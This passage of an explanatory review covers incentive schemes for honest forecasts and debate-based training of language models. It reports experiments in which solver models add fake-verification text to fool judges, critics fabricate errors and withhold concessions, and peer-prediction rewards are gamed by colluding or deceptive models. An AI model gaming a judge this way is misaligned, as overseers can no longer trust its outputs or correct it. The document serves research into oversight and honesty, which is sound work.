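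| What students learned about the others | Forecasts, noncompetitive pay | Forecasts, competitive pay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.11 | 12.36 |
| Cards turned over | 11.94 | 12.70 |
| Scores | 11.48 | 13.40 |
| Both | 12.48 | 13.46 |

Brookins and colleagues then adjusted for how each student had played in the first block and how lucky they had been. Among students who knew nothing about the others, competition lowered the number of forecasts by 1.15, so they gathered more evidence for each one (p = 0.092). Among those who knew something, competition raised the number by 0.98, so they gathered less (p = 0.011).

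Brookins and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. People facing a hard task often forget that it is hard for everyone. A student who knows nothing about the others may expect to come last and play it safe to avoid the lowest rate of pay. Once students see that the others are doing about as well, they lose that fear, and competition encourages risk as it usually does. The students didn't seem to be imitating anyone, since almost none reported doing so and the choices within a group didn't converge.

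The reversal is fragile, because the increase in evidence gathered without feedback was only marginally significant and vanished in the third and fourth blocks. Under competitive pay, students who received feedback gathered less evidence than those who didn't, and this difference did last.

Gathering more evidence per forecast also lowered the expected score in this task. Turning over 5 cards gives a 71% chance of being right and turning over 10 gives 79%, so two forecasts based on 5 cards each add 0.83 to the expected score, while one based on 10 adds 0.59. A student who cared only about average earnings should always have turned over 5. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how competition changes people's caution than of whether it makes them better researchers. A model trained to maximize average reward may have nothing like a fear of coming last.

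### Paying advisers for each other's performance

The students could not help or mislead each other. In *The Design of Information Acquisition and Sharing*, Migrow and Squintani (2023) study a company whose managers can do both. Two managers run divisions in different markets, and each must fit a decision to local conditions. Conditions in the two markets are identical with some probability and otherwise unrelated. Each manager can pay for research on their own market and then send the other a message, which may be a lie. Headquarters can base a manager's pay on the results of either division.

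Migrow and Squintani note that relative pay encourages managers to do research but may discourage them from sharing it. They prove that managers will pass on findings truthfully only if the other division's success doesn't reduce their own pay. Relative pay breaks this condition. Paying each manager only for their own division's success just meets it, because the manager then has no reason to lie. Adding even a tiny reward for the other division's success gives the manager a reason to tell the truth.

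The same adjustment works for accuracy scores. Adding a fraction of the other adviser's score keeps honesty optimal for the same reason that subtracting it does. With a stake of 4 and a share of one tenth, an adviser earns 0.2 by showing a proof to another who is guessing. Lichtendahl and Winkler developed strictly proper *joint scoring rules* with the similar aim of overcoming forecasters' competitive instincts and getting them to cooperate.

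Migrow and Squintani find that headquarters should sometimes pay each manager *only* for the other's performance. Suppose the two markets are certain to be identical. A manager who skips the research can still rely on the other's message, so the average squared error in their own division rises only from 0.042 to 0.056. But they also have to invent a message to send. The other manager trusts it, so the error in the other division rises more than twice as much, from 0.042 to 0.073. A bonus tied to the other division is therefore the cheaper way to prevent shirking. The maximum bonus must be 32 times the cost of the research, compared with 72 times if it is tied to the manager's own division.

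This holds if the probability that the markets are identical is above about 0.80 and research is cheap enough for both managers to do it. In less similar markets, paying each manager for their own results is cheaper. If research is also fairly expensive, headquarters may do best by having both managers do research without sharing their findings, because a manager who expects to receive the other's findings has less reason to look for their own.

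The result also depends on managers hiding that they did no research. If a manager admits it, the other ignores the message, the damage stays mostly in the first manager's division, and own-performance pay is always best. A developer who logs an AI adviser's searches can often see whether it did any research, which weakens the case for paying it by another adviser's results. Even with logs, relative pay would still give a model that did search a reason to keep its findings from its rival.

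### Is opposition worth having for itself?

If someone can establish the facts, a single adviser paid for accuracy will look for evidence on both sides and has no reason to hide what it finds. With several advisers, sealed reports prevent copying, and separate scores leave them free to share evidence afterward. Making them rivals adds little and loses the decision-maker their cooperation.

Opposition can give an adviser a reason to point out the other's mistakes, but even a correlation of −1 between their payoffs doesn't guarantee it. Constant-sum verdict pay and relative scoring oppose the advisers equally, but only verdict pay encourages them to expose each other's errors. Under verdict pay, an adviser gains when the regulator realizes that the other side is wrong, so it brings the error into the open. Relative scoring rewards an adviser for the other side's error itself, so an adviser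 that spots a flaw in its rival's reasoning does best to keep quiet until the reports are final, because the rival might otherwise correct it.

The better argument for opposition is that a decision-maker can't always list in advance the facts worth scoring, and an opponent paid by the verdict has a reason to look for damaging facts missing from the list. On this argument, conflict is useful because it helps find and disclose facts, not because it is good in itself. That is a reason to use verdict pay even where accuracy pay works well on every question the decision-maker knows how to ask.

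## What if correctness is checked late, for one option only, or never?

Accuracy pay requires a standard of correctness that is independent of the decision-maker. Suppose nobody will ever learn for certain whether the drug has a hidden harm, so the regulator grades the adviser against its own ruling. The adviser is then rewarded whenever the regulator agrees with it, which is a form of verdict pay. Unlike an advocate, this adviser can choose its side, and it does best by choosing the one that is easier to argue.

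Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, draws the same line for paid advice from language models: a report should influence the decision, but it "must not write its own answer key." Even a little influence over the ruling tempts an adviser to use it. Suppose an adviser thinks the probability of harm is 1/2 but can raise the chance of a "harmful" ruling to 0.6 by arguing for it. Arguing for that ruling and reporting 0.6 raises the adviser's expected pay by 0.01 of the stake under the quadratic score and by 0.1 under the two-sided bet.

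An independent check avoids this problem but may be too expensive to make every time, and it may be wrong or come years later.

### Rare checks

Suppose the regulator can establish the truth in only a share π of cases and pays nothing in the others. A search adds 1/4 to the adviser's chance of winning the two-sided bet, so it adds πS/4 to the expected reward, where S is the stake. The adviser therefore searches if S is at least 4/π. If the regulator checks one case in ten, the stake rises from 4 to 40, but the average payment stays at 3 because the adviser collects ten times as much one tenth as often. Dividing by π works for any other score too, but a regulator who can never pay more than 20 has to check at least one case in five.

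The adviser must not be able to predict or influence which cases the regulator checks. Della Penna's guarantee for random audits fails if the chance of an audit depends on the report, because an adviser can then misreport where audits are rare. For instance, a regulator who investigates only alarming reports gives advisers a reason to file reassuring ones.

A developer training a model can leave out the unchecked cases and use the ordinary stake on the rest. As long as the model can't tell checked cases from unchecked ones, the habits it learns on the former should carry over to the latter, though no theorem guarantees this.

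The regulator could also let a cheap automated reviewer settle the cases it doesn't check itself. But an adviser may sway the reviewer or exploit its known biases. Suppose an adviser has searched for the harm and not found it. An honest bet on "no harm" wins about 67% of the time and a false bet on "harm" about 33%. If the reviewer's biases can shift these chances by up to 25 percentage points, the honest bet may win only 42% of the time and the false one 58%. Raising the stake doesn't help, because it raises the reward for lying in the same proportion. Honesty becomes the better strategy again, by Della Penna's formula, if the regulator establishes the truth in more than a third of cases, chosen at random.

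### Mistaken checks

Now suppose that someone checks every case but gets it wrong with probability e, whichever way the truth lies. An adviser who would win the two-sided bet with probability w under a perfect check now wins with probability

(1 − e)w + e(1 − w) = e + (1 − 2e)w.

The adviser receives the first e whatever it does, so only the second term rewards a search, and the incentive shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e. The quadratic score suffers more. Its gain from a search depends on the square of how far the search moves the adviser's forecast of the check, so it shrinks by (1 − 2e)². In the drug example, the smallest stakes become:

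| Error rate of the check | Two-sided bet | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 18.75 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 48 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 300 |

At an error rate of one half, the check is a coin toss and no stake is large enough.

Errors in the check also change how to interpret an honest report, because the adviser is now forecasting the check's result instead of the harm. With an error rate of 0.1, an adviser that has proof of the harm gets the best expected quadratic score by reporting 0.9. A regulator who knows the error rate e can convert a report r back into the adviser's belief with the formula (r − e)/(1 − 2e).

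Errors that run mostly in one direction can bring withholding back. If a check misses 60% of real harms and never raises a false alarm, an adviser with proof of harm expects the check to find nothing more often than not. In an even-money bet, it therefore does best to bet on "no harm" and withhold the proof. The regulator can correct for this by paying four times as much for a winning bet on "harm", because this check reports harm in only 20% of cases. But the regulator has to know how often the check misses, and a model may learn to exploit mistakes that its developer hasn't noticed.

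### Late checks

A drug's rare side effects can take years to appear. A human adviser who would give up a tenth of a payment to receive it a year sooner needs a stake of 4.44 instead of 4 if the truth is known after one year, and 6.77 if it is known after five. Someone also has to guarantee the money for that long, and the adviser has to believe it will be paid.

Delay doesn't reduce the reward for a model in training, but the developer can't wait for the outcome, because by then a newer model will usually have replaced the one that made the forecast. The developer can instead train on old cases with known outcomes. But if the model's training data already contains those outcomes, the model can earn the reward by recalling them, without learning anything about searching.

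Another way is to accept an early check that is sometimes wrong. If a second team can re-examine the safety records within a month and is wrong 10% of the time, the two-sided bet needs a stake of 5, compared with 6.77 when a perfect answer arrives in five years. Della Penna lists later reports among the possible substitutes for the truth, and names collusion and shared errors as their characteristic risks. The first adviser must not choose which later report counts or write the summary that the second team reads, because it would then again be influencing the answer it is graded against.

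### Seeing only the chosen option's outcome

Whether the drug has a hidden harm doesn't depend on the regulator's decision. But many forecasts are about what a decision would lead to, and the decision-maker sees the result of only the option chosen. Suppose a health agency can fund one of two treatment programs. An adviser knows that program 1 would succeed with probability 0.6 and program 2 with probability 0.1. The agency asks the adviser for both probabilities, funds the program with the higher reported probability, and applies the quadratic score to the forecast for that program.

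An honest adviser with belief q expects a payment of 1 − q(1 − q), which is 0.76 if the agency funds option 1 and 0.91 if it funds option 2. Option 2 pays more because it is almost certain to fail, which makes its outcome easier to predict. The adviser therefore understates the better option's chance of success. It can report 0.05 for option 1 and an honest 0.1 for option 2, and the agency will fund a program that fails nine times out of ten. The agency can't detect the lie because it never tries option 1.

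*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows a related problem in *decision markets*, where experts revise a public forecast for each option and earn money for improving on the previous one. In one example, a company is choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of turning a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert says so, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert also claims that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar and the expert expects to earn 2/9, so the expert prefers the option on which the market was most wrong.

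#### Choosing at random

One remedy is to choose partly at random and divide the score by the probability of the option that comes up. Suppose the agency funds the better-looking program with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. An honest adviser now expects

0.9 × (0.76/0.9) + 0.1 × (0.91/0.1) = 0.76 + 0.91 = 1.67.

The probabilities cancel, so the adviser can't gain by steering the choice and does best by being honest about both programs. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If any question might be graded, and the less likely ones count for proportionally more, students have reason to prepare for all of them. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) applies the same reweighting to learning agents that advise a common decision-maker.

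Securing honesty this way lowers the agency's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.55. If it funds the worse program only one time in a hundred, the chance rises to 0.595, but the adviser's score on that program is then multiplied by 100. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, prove that the largest possible payment grows without limit as the chance of trying some option approaches zero. They also prove that a market can't make honesty strictly best for every forecast unless every option has some chance of being chosen. Advisers must also believe that the agency will carry out a bad choice if the lottery selects it, which is hard to imagine when patients' lives are at stake. An AI developer can sometimes avoid the problem by running both options in a simulation and scoring both forecasts.

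#### Paying for success

The second remedy requires honesty only about the best option. Othman and Sandholm, whose work Chen and colleagues extended, showed that a decision-maker who always takes the best-looking option can't make an adviser strictly honest about every option. For options that either succeed or fail, though, they found rules under which the adviser reveals the best option and forecasts its result honestly. The adviser's forecasts for the other options may be wrong, but the decision-maker doesn't need them.

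The ordinary quadratic score can't do this, because it rewards a certain failure as highly as a certain success. Subtracting 1 whenever the chosen program fails fixes this. The adviser then expects 0.76 − 0.4 = 0.36 from option 1 and 0.91 − 0.9 = 0.01 from option 2, so it steers the agency toward option 1. The deduction doesn't depend on the report, so the adviser still does best by reporting 0.6.

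A simpler contract gives the adviser a fixed share of what the decision turns out to be worth. Chen and colleagues suggest a percentage of the realized profit, and Oesterheld and Conitzer also study payment in proportion to realized value. This aligns the adviser's interests with the decision-maker's. But, as with Zermeño Vallés's single-formula contracts, the adviser earns nothing for research that doesn't change its recommendation. For example, suppose a study would move the forecast for option 1 from 0.6 to either 0.4 or 0.8, with equal chances, and option 1 would remain the better program in both cases. The study would earn the adviser nothing under a fixed share, but it would add 0.04 to the adviser's expected pay under the adjusted quadratic score, which also rewards knowing how likely success is. Chen and colleagues' results on recommendations cover only a single expert, and they leave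 open how to divide the credit among several.

#### Making advisers compete

With several advisers, the decision-maker can pay each for being more accurate than the others, as in relative scoring. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) finds that a zero-sum score lets the decision-maker always take the best option, without choosing at random, if the decision-maker judges each option by the most favorable forecast any adviser gives for it.

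Suppose two advisers both know the true probabilities. One reports 0.05 for option 1 to steer the agency toward option 2, but the other honestly reports 0.6, so the agency still funds option 1. The liar then expects a score of 0.46 against its rival's 0.76, and loses the difference of 0.30. An adviser also gains nothing by making the outcome more predictable, because that raises both scores equally. Rivalry is therefore more useful here than when the truth emerges whatever the decision-maker does.

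It works less well if one adviser knows more than the other about a particular option. That adviser expects to win by more if the agency chooses that option, just as the expert on solar power earned money only if the company chose solar.

### Advisers with a stake in the decision

The advisers so far have cared about the decision only because it affects their score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers an adviser who also benefits from the decision itself. A mayor wants to hold a ceremony in the park but will rent a banquet hall if rain is likely. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it. The choice of venue doesn't affect the weather, so the mayor can always check the forecast.

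Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the reported chance of rain is above 0.5. The forecaster earns a quadratic score with a stake of 1, plus a kickback worth 0.1 if the mayor rents the hall. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.4 loses only about 0.01 in expected score by reporting just over 0.5, and gains 0.1 from the kickback. The forecaster gains by lying in this way for any belief between about 0.18 and 0.5.

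Boutilier's solution is a *compensation rule*, which pays a proper score minus whatever the adviser gains from the decision. Here the mayor could add 0.1 to the forecaster's pay whenever she chooses the park. The forecaster then has nothing to gain from the hall and reports honestly. The rule fully removes the incentive to lie only if the mayor knows the size of the kickback. If she underestimates it by 0.02, the forecaster will still lie when the chance of rain is less than about 0.14 below the threshold. Boutilier derives general limits on how far an adviser will misreport, and how much the decision-maker can lose, when the decision-maker knows the adviser's interests only roughly.

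The mayor could also raise the stake. With a stake of 100 and no compensation, the forecaster lies only if the chance of rain is between 0.47 and 0.5. Della Penna shows that a large enough stake can outweigh any fixed outside interest, provided the adviser can't influence the check too much. But a drug manufacturer may stand to gain billions from a favorable decision, and no regulator will offer a forecasting prize that large.

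### When nobody ever learns the truth

*Peer prediction* scores each report against other reports instead of the truth. Suppose two advisers examine separate evidence about whether a drug is harmful. The prior probability of harm is 1/2, and each adviser reads the evidence correctly 80% of the time. The regulator pays each adviser if their answers match. If both report honestly, they match when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of a match is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. An adviser who guesses matches half the time, so examining the evidence raises an adviser's expected pay by 18% of the payment for a match.

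If the regulator could check the truth, examining the evidence would add 0.3. Checking against one other adviser, who has an error rate e of 0.2, gives 1 − 2e = 0.6 of that gain, or 0.18. If the regulator instead checks against the majority of nine others, each as accurate as the first, the majority is right 98% of the time and the gain rises to 0.29. Della Penna proves that the incentive approaches its full strength as the group grows, provided the regulator leaves the adviser's own report out of the majority.

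All this depends on the advisers making mistakes independently. Two copies of one model that misread a table in the same way will always give matching answers, and each collects the full payment, while a third adviser that read the table correctly earns nothing. Two advisers that never look at the evidence and always answer "no harm" also match every time.

A better formula removes the reward for always giving the same answer. It pays an adviser for how much its answer improves a prediction of someone else's answer:

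log Pr(other's answer | this answer) − log Pr(other's answer).

An adviser who says "no harm" in every case doesn't help predict anything and earns zero. But this formula still rewards easy observations that everyone shares. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, give the example of asking which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. An expert who knows this may still say Florida to match the others.

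Kong and Schoenebeck also describe students who grade each other's essays. Students who judge an essay's quality are right 70% of the time, those who judge only its style and grammar are right about those 90% of the time, and anyone can see how long it is. Two students therefore agree 58% of the time if both judge quality, 82% if both judge style and grammar, and always if both look at length. Under either formula, students earn the most by grading on length, even though length is unrelated to quality in this example.

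Their remedy is to ask each grader for an assessment and, optionally, for a guess at what a less careful grader would say. The payment then rewards information that less careful graders don't have. This assumes that experts know what less informed people believe. For example, someone who knows the answer is Maine can expect others to say Florida. The remedy doesn't help when the best-informed advisers share a mistake that none of them recognizes.

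#### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tested peer prediction as a training reward in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Four copies of Llama, one instructed to deceive, answered questions from a set of about 37,000. A much smaller model, with 135 million parameters, estimated how well each answer predicted the others, using the formula above. The researchers then trained the deceptive model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones.

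This training restored most of the lost accuracy without using any correct answers. It also worked better than having a model with 7 billion parameters grade the answers directly. In separate tests of whether the scores could be used to distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones, direct grading did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of the grader. Peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak predictor can't work out the answer alone, so it relies more on the other answers, and a misleading one harms its prediction more.

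The results also confirm the weakness the theory predicts. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. A smaller predictor was more resistant to deception, though its results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues call protection against collusion an open problem.

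The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy also varied by subject. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. This may be partly because models share misconceptions about facts, as the Florida example suggests, but are less likely to make the same slip in a long calculation.

Peer prediction had little effect on the original Llama model, which had not gone through the deceptive training. The experiment therefore shows that the reward can bring back knowledge a model has learned to hide, but gives no sign that it makes a model look for evidence it doesn't already have.

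## What do language models learn when they are rewarded for winning the verdict?

Language models trained to win a judge's verdict learn whatever persuades the judge, whether that is giving better answers or using tricks. A model without an opponent soon relies on tricks. Adding an opponent can keep the model working on the task, but the opponent may learn to attack good answers as well as bad ones, even if instructed to confirm the good ones.

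### From a game about pixels to a training method

When Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, language models could not yet hold a real argument, so the first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the correct digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two players took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge sided with the honest player on 88.9% of the images. That share fell to 74.4% when the dishonest player didn't have to name a digit in advance and could adapt the lie to the pixels already revealed.

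Search programs played both sides, so the experiment showed that honesty can be the winning strategy, but not that training would find it. Irving and colleagues worried that training might alternate between honesty and lying, because once both models are honest, they get no practice at catching lies, and lying becomes a winning strategy again. They also expected a losing player to gamble on misleading arguments, because a narrow loss counts the same as a heavy one. Rewarding both players for honesty looked safer at first, but nobody had an independent definition of honesty to use for the reward, so the players could have agreed on a consistent set of lies.

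### Debaters with assigned sides

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first training experiment to make a judge more accurate. Two copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, argued about short stories that the judge couldn't read, as in the human debates of Michael and colleagues. Each copy had to defend an assigned answer, so one always argued for a false answer. Irving and colleagues had wanted to avoid this by letting the players choose their positions and even agree.

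For each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side, and training favored the one that left the judge more confident in that side at the end of the debate. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that Arnesen and colleagues had adjusted using human judgments. Before the adjustment, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

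Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, even though the reward never used the correct answers. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more persuasive. The judge accepted their answer about half the time, up from 36%, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

By the end of training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before, while the consultant quoted 70% fewer, though the decrease was only marginally significant. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated the first. The consultant had also adapted to one particular judge. When Arnesen and colleagues used a different judge, the correlation between win rates under the two judges was 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants.

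So competition made the models disclose more, as the theory of opposed advocates predicts. It did much less to make them expose each other's errors. Arnesen and colleagues compared debates with other ways of presenting the arguments:

| What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposed consultants separately, with the verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Two opposed consultants side by side | 75% |
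| A debate | 77% |

Most of the gain over a single consultant comes from hearing both sides, even if neither has seen the other's case. Debates with one speech per side and no replies were as accurate as longer ones. The debater, a small model from 2024, may simply have been bad at refutation.

### A solver alone and a solver with a critic

Kenton and colleagues let the solver choose its own answer, and only the critic has a fixed side. The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The solver and the critic are the same model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with different instructions. Each reasons in private and shows the other player and the judge only its final text. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which doesn't change during training and solves 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The solver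 starts slightly below that level and soon surpasses it.

The solver's reward is the fraction of the judge's eight votes it wins, and the critic's reward is the remaining fraction. This makes the reward less erratic than a single vote would, and it should also discourage the gambling that worried Irving and colleagues. Suppose the solver has a wrong answer. A plain explanation would win two of the eight votes, while a bluff would win all eight one time in five and none otherwise. If the reward depended only on winning a majority, the solver would do better to bluff, because the plain explanation would never win. When the reward is the fraction of votes, the plain explanation is better, with a reward of 0.25 against an average of 0.2 for the bluff.

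| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer checker | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovers about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on the judge instead of an answer checker. The two-point difference is small. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that it is real, but acknowledge that this figure is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison is based on three training runs without a critic, four with one, and a single run with the answer checker.

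Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without reference answers can't see when accuracy peaks, and so can't tell when to stop training.

The fall in accuracy went along with a decline in the judge's reliability. Kenton and colleagues measure this with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 if every verdict is right and about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Let a and b be the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and c and d the numbers of wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. The coefficient is

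(ad − bc)/√[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)].

Suppose 70 out of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 15 of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.49. If the solver becomes more persuasive and the judge accepts 69 correct solutions and 27 wrong ones, the judge's accuracy falls only from 80% to 72%, but the coefficient falls to 0.20. The judge now accepts 96 of the 100 solutions, so its verdicts are little help in telling which ones are correct.

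Without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily. The solver learned to make its answer look already verified by adding text unrelated to the mathematics. Such text appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver didn't develop these habits, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

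The tricks may spread so easily partly because they work on every problem. When Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a fifth of the data, the gap in performance between training problems and new ones grew much wider for a model rewarded by the answer checker, but only slightly wider for the solver rewarded by the judge. They suggest that the judge makes similar mistakes on all problems, whereas a mathematical skill helps with only some of them.

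Kenton and colleagues also tested whether training went in circles, as Irving and colleagues had feared it might, by pitting each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The solver improved until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%. Neither seemed to lose old skills after that.

### What the critic learned to withhold

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. Critics told to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions ended up behaving the same way as critics told to present the strongest case against the solver.

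The reward gives the critic a reason to object even when the solution is correct. Suppose the judge would give such a solution all eight votes if the critic agreed. The critic earns nothing by conceding but 0.125 for an objection that wins one vote. Kenton and colleagues found that critics late in training did point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, but also quibbled about the wording of the problem. The quibbles sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority.

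Constant-sum rewards train a critic not to tell the judge when it has checked a solution and found nothing wrong, even though the judge could use that information. Suppose 70% of solutions are correct, and an honest but fallible critic concedes on 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. A concession then raises the probability that the solution is correct from 70% to about 90%. If the critic objects to every solution, the objection alone leaves the probability at 70%, and the judge learns something only if the objection contains a claim the judge can check.

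The experiment made checking harder than it needed to be. Kenton and colleagues told the judge to consider only whether the final answer was correct. Flawed reasoning can still lead to a correct answer, so even after the critic found a real mistake, the judge might have had to solve the problem itself.

The critic also had to keep its text short. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the work that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. A solver learns from the difference between the rewards for correct and wrong answers. If correct answers win 90% of the votes and wrong ones 40%, the difference is 0.5. If the critic is so persuasive that correct answers win 2% and wrong ones 1%, the difference is only 0.01, which random variation in the votes can easily hide.

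Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, kept the game balanced. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but the solver remained accurate. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training probably teaches models to fool the judge by default. The drawback of the limits is that some mistakes take more than 150 words to explain.

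In their post, Kenton and colleagues compare the ideal critic to a defense attorney who argues as hard as possible regardless of the facts. They can tolerate a dishonest critic because they discard it after training and keep only the solver's first answer. The drug regulator in the running example can't tolerate a dishonest adviser, since it needs reliable reports from both.

### A critic that knows the answer

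The critic's reward leveled off early in training, which could have meant that it was bad at spotting errors. To find out, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained only the critic, this time using the correct answers to determine its reward. In one experiment, the critic classified each solution as right or wrong and earned a reward when its classification was correct. In the other, it earned a reward when the *judge* reached the correct verdict after reading its text.

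The critic learned to classify solutions well but improved only slowly at convincing the judge of the truth. It could therefore recognize correct solutions, but the constant-sum reward gave it no incentive to use that ability to help the judge. The slow progress in the second experiment shows that an incentive to help the judge reach the right verdict isn't enough either.

Kenton and colleagues don't know why progress was slow, but suggest that the judge was too erratic or too stubborn. If the judge is so stubborn that the critic's text changes its vote in only one case in ten, then knowing the truth affects the critic's reward in at most one case in ten. A critic rewarded directly for its own classification benefits from knowing the truth every time. The two experiments set different tasks, however, so their rewards aren't directly comparable.

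### Weaker judges and dishonest instructions

A less capable judge should depend more on what the players tell it. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, the solver misled this judge even sooner than the stronger one. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver answer the critic helped further, making the solver almost as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and a critic. The reply had made no difference with the stronger judge, which the critic alone had kept reliable.

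The arguments were poor, though. The critic relied mostly on bluffs, including made-up errors, and the solver responded with more forceful language. The judge nevertheless seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics when it read the reply.

In another set of runs, the solver was instructed to give a convincing wrong answer. Its accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to roughly the usual peak. The solver learned to ignore the instruction because solving the problem was the easier way to win. This is reassuring about rewarding models for winning the verdict, although Kenton and colleagues call it a fairly mild test. A model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one instructed to do so.

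The critic, by contrast, kept fabricating errors throughout training when instructed to lead the weakened judge to the wrong conclusion. These fabrications won votes, so training did not remove them as it had removed the dishonesty that lost votes. The judge became less reliable, but the solver still improved about as much as it did against an ordinary critic.

### When the critic fools the judge

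The solver can improve even while the critic makes the judge worse. Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver also became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The solver can still learn from such a judge, as long as the judge rejects correct answers less often than wrong ones.

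Wells and colleagues trained a less capable model (Qwen3-30B) than Kenton and colleagues did, and used easier problems, most of which it could already solve. Kenton and colleagues believe this is why the other team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which left it some room to improve. That team's judge could also already tell most correct solutions from wrong ones, so the critic could add little by finding real errors. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, both players still had much to learn about the mathematics.

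That may explain why one critic produced empty rhetoric and the other kept the judge fairly reliable. But the word limits may matter just as much, since Kenton and colleagues' own critic dominated the game when there were no limits. No experiment has varied the difficulty of the problems and the length of the critiques separately, so the more favorable result could depend on either.

### Does the critic need to be an opponent?

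Perhaps the judge benefits from a second opinion, and rewarding the critic for winning adds nothing. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested this in 2026 without training any models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored every pair. The researchers then imitated training by drawing several solutions at random and keeping the one with the best score. The top-scoring solution has an 18% chance of being selected with ten draws, compared with 2% with one.

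On programming problems, selecting solutions this way made them less accurate without a critic and more accurate with one. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference, either there or on the two other kinds of task. The main experiment covered only 28 questions, and Arcadia Alignment considers it inconclusive about whether improving the critic helps.

Preliminary runs led Kenton and colleagues to the opposite conclusion. Critics that didn't learn alongside the solver gave results similar to or worse than having no critic, as did a version of the game that allowed draws. The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that long training can reveal a trick that works on all questions, while selecting among 50 answers to one question can't. If so, a fixed critic would be enough for a short optimization but not for a long one.

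Competition between solvers does not replace a critic. Kenton and colleagues also showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one the judge preferred. This setup was also constant-sum, but neither solution included a critique of the other, and the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster than when it had no competitor.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied critics that had no reason to oppose the solver. They did not train any models, and they let each critic decide whether to agree with the solution. Using five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, they compared judging with a critic to judging from only the solver's answer and its defense of that answer. The critic improved the judge's score by about 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two.

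The score is the *macro-F1*, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by accepting every solution. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that does this is right 60.8% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better at classifying solutions than the judge was when it saw only the answer, and the judge checked what the critic told it. The judge did its own checking in at least 91% of the correct debate verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less after reading a critique. In one of those pairs, the rate of checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one.

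Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions it accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected hardly changed. This is useful for training, because accepting a wrong solution rewards the solver for a mistake. Replies after the first critique had almost no effect.

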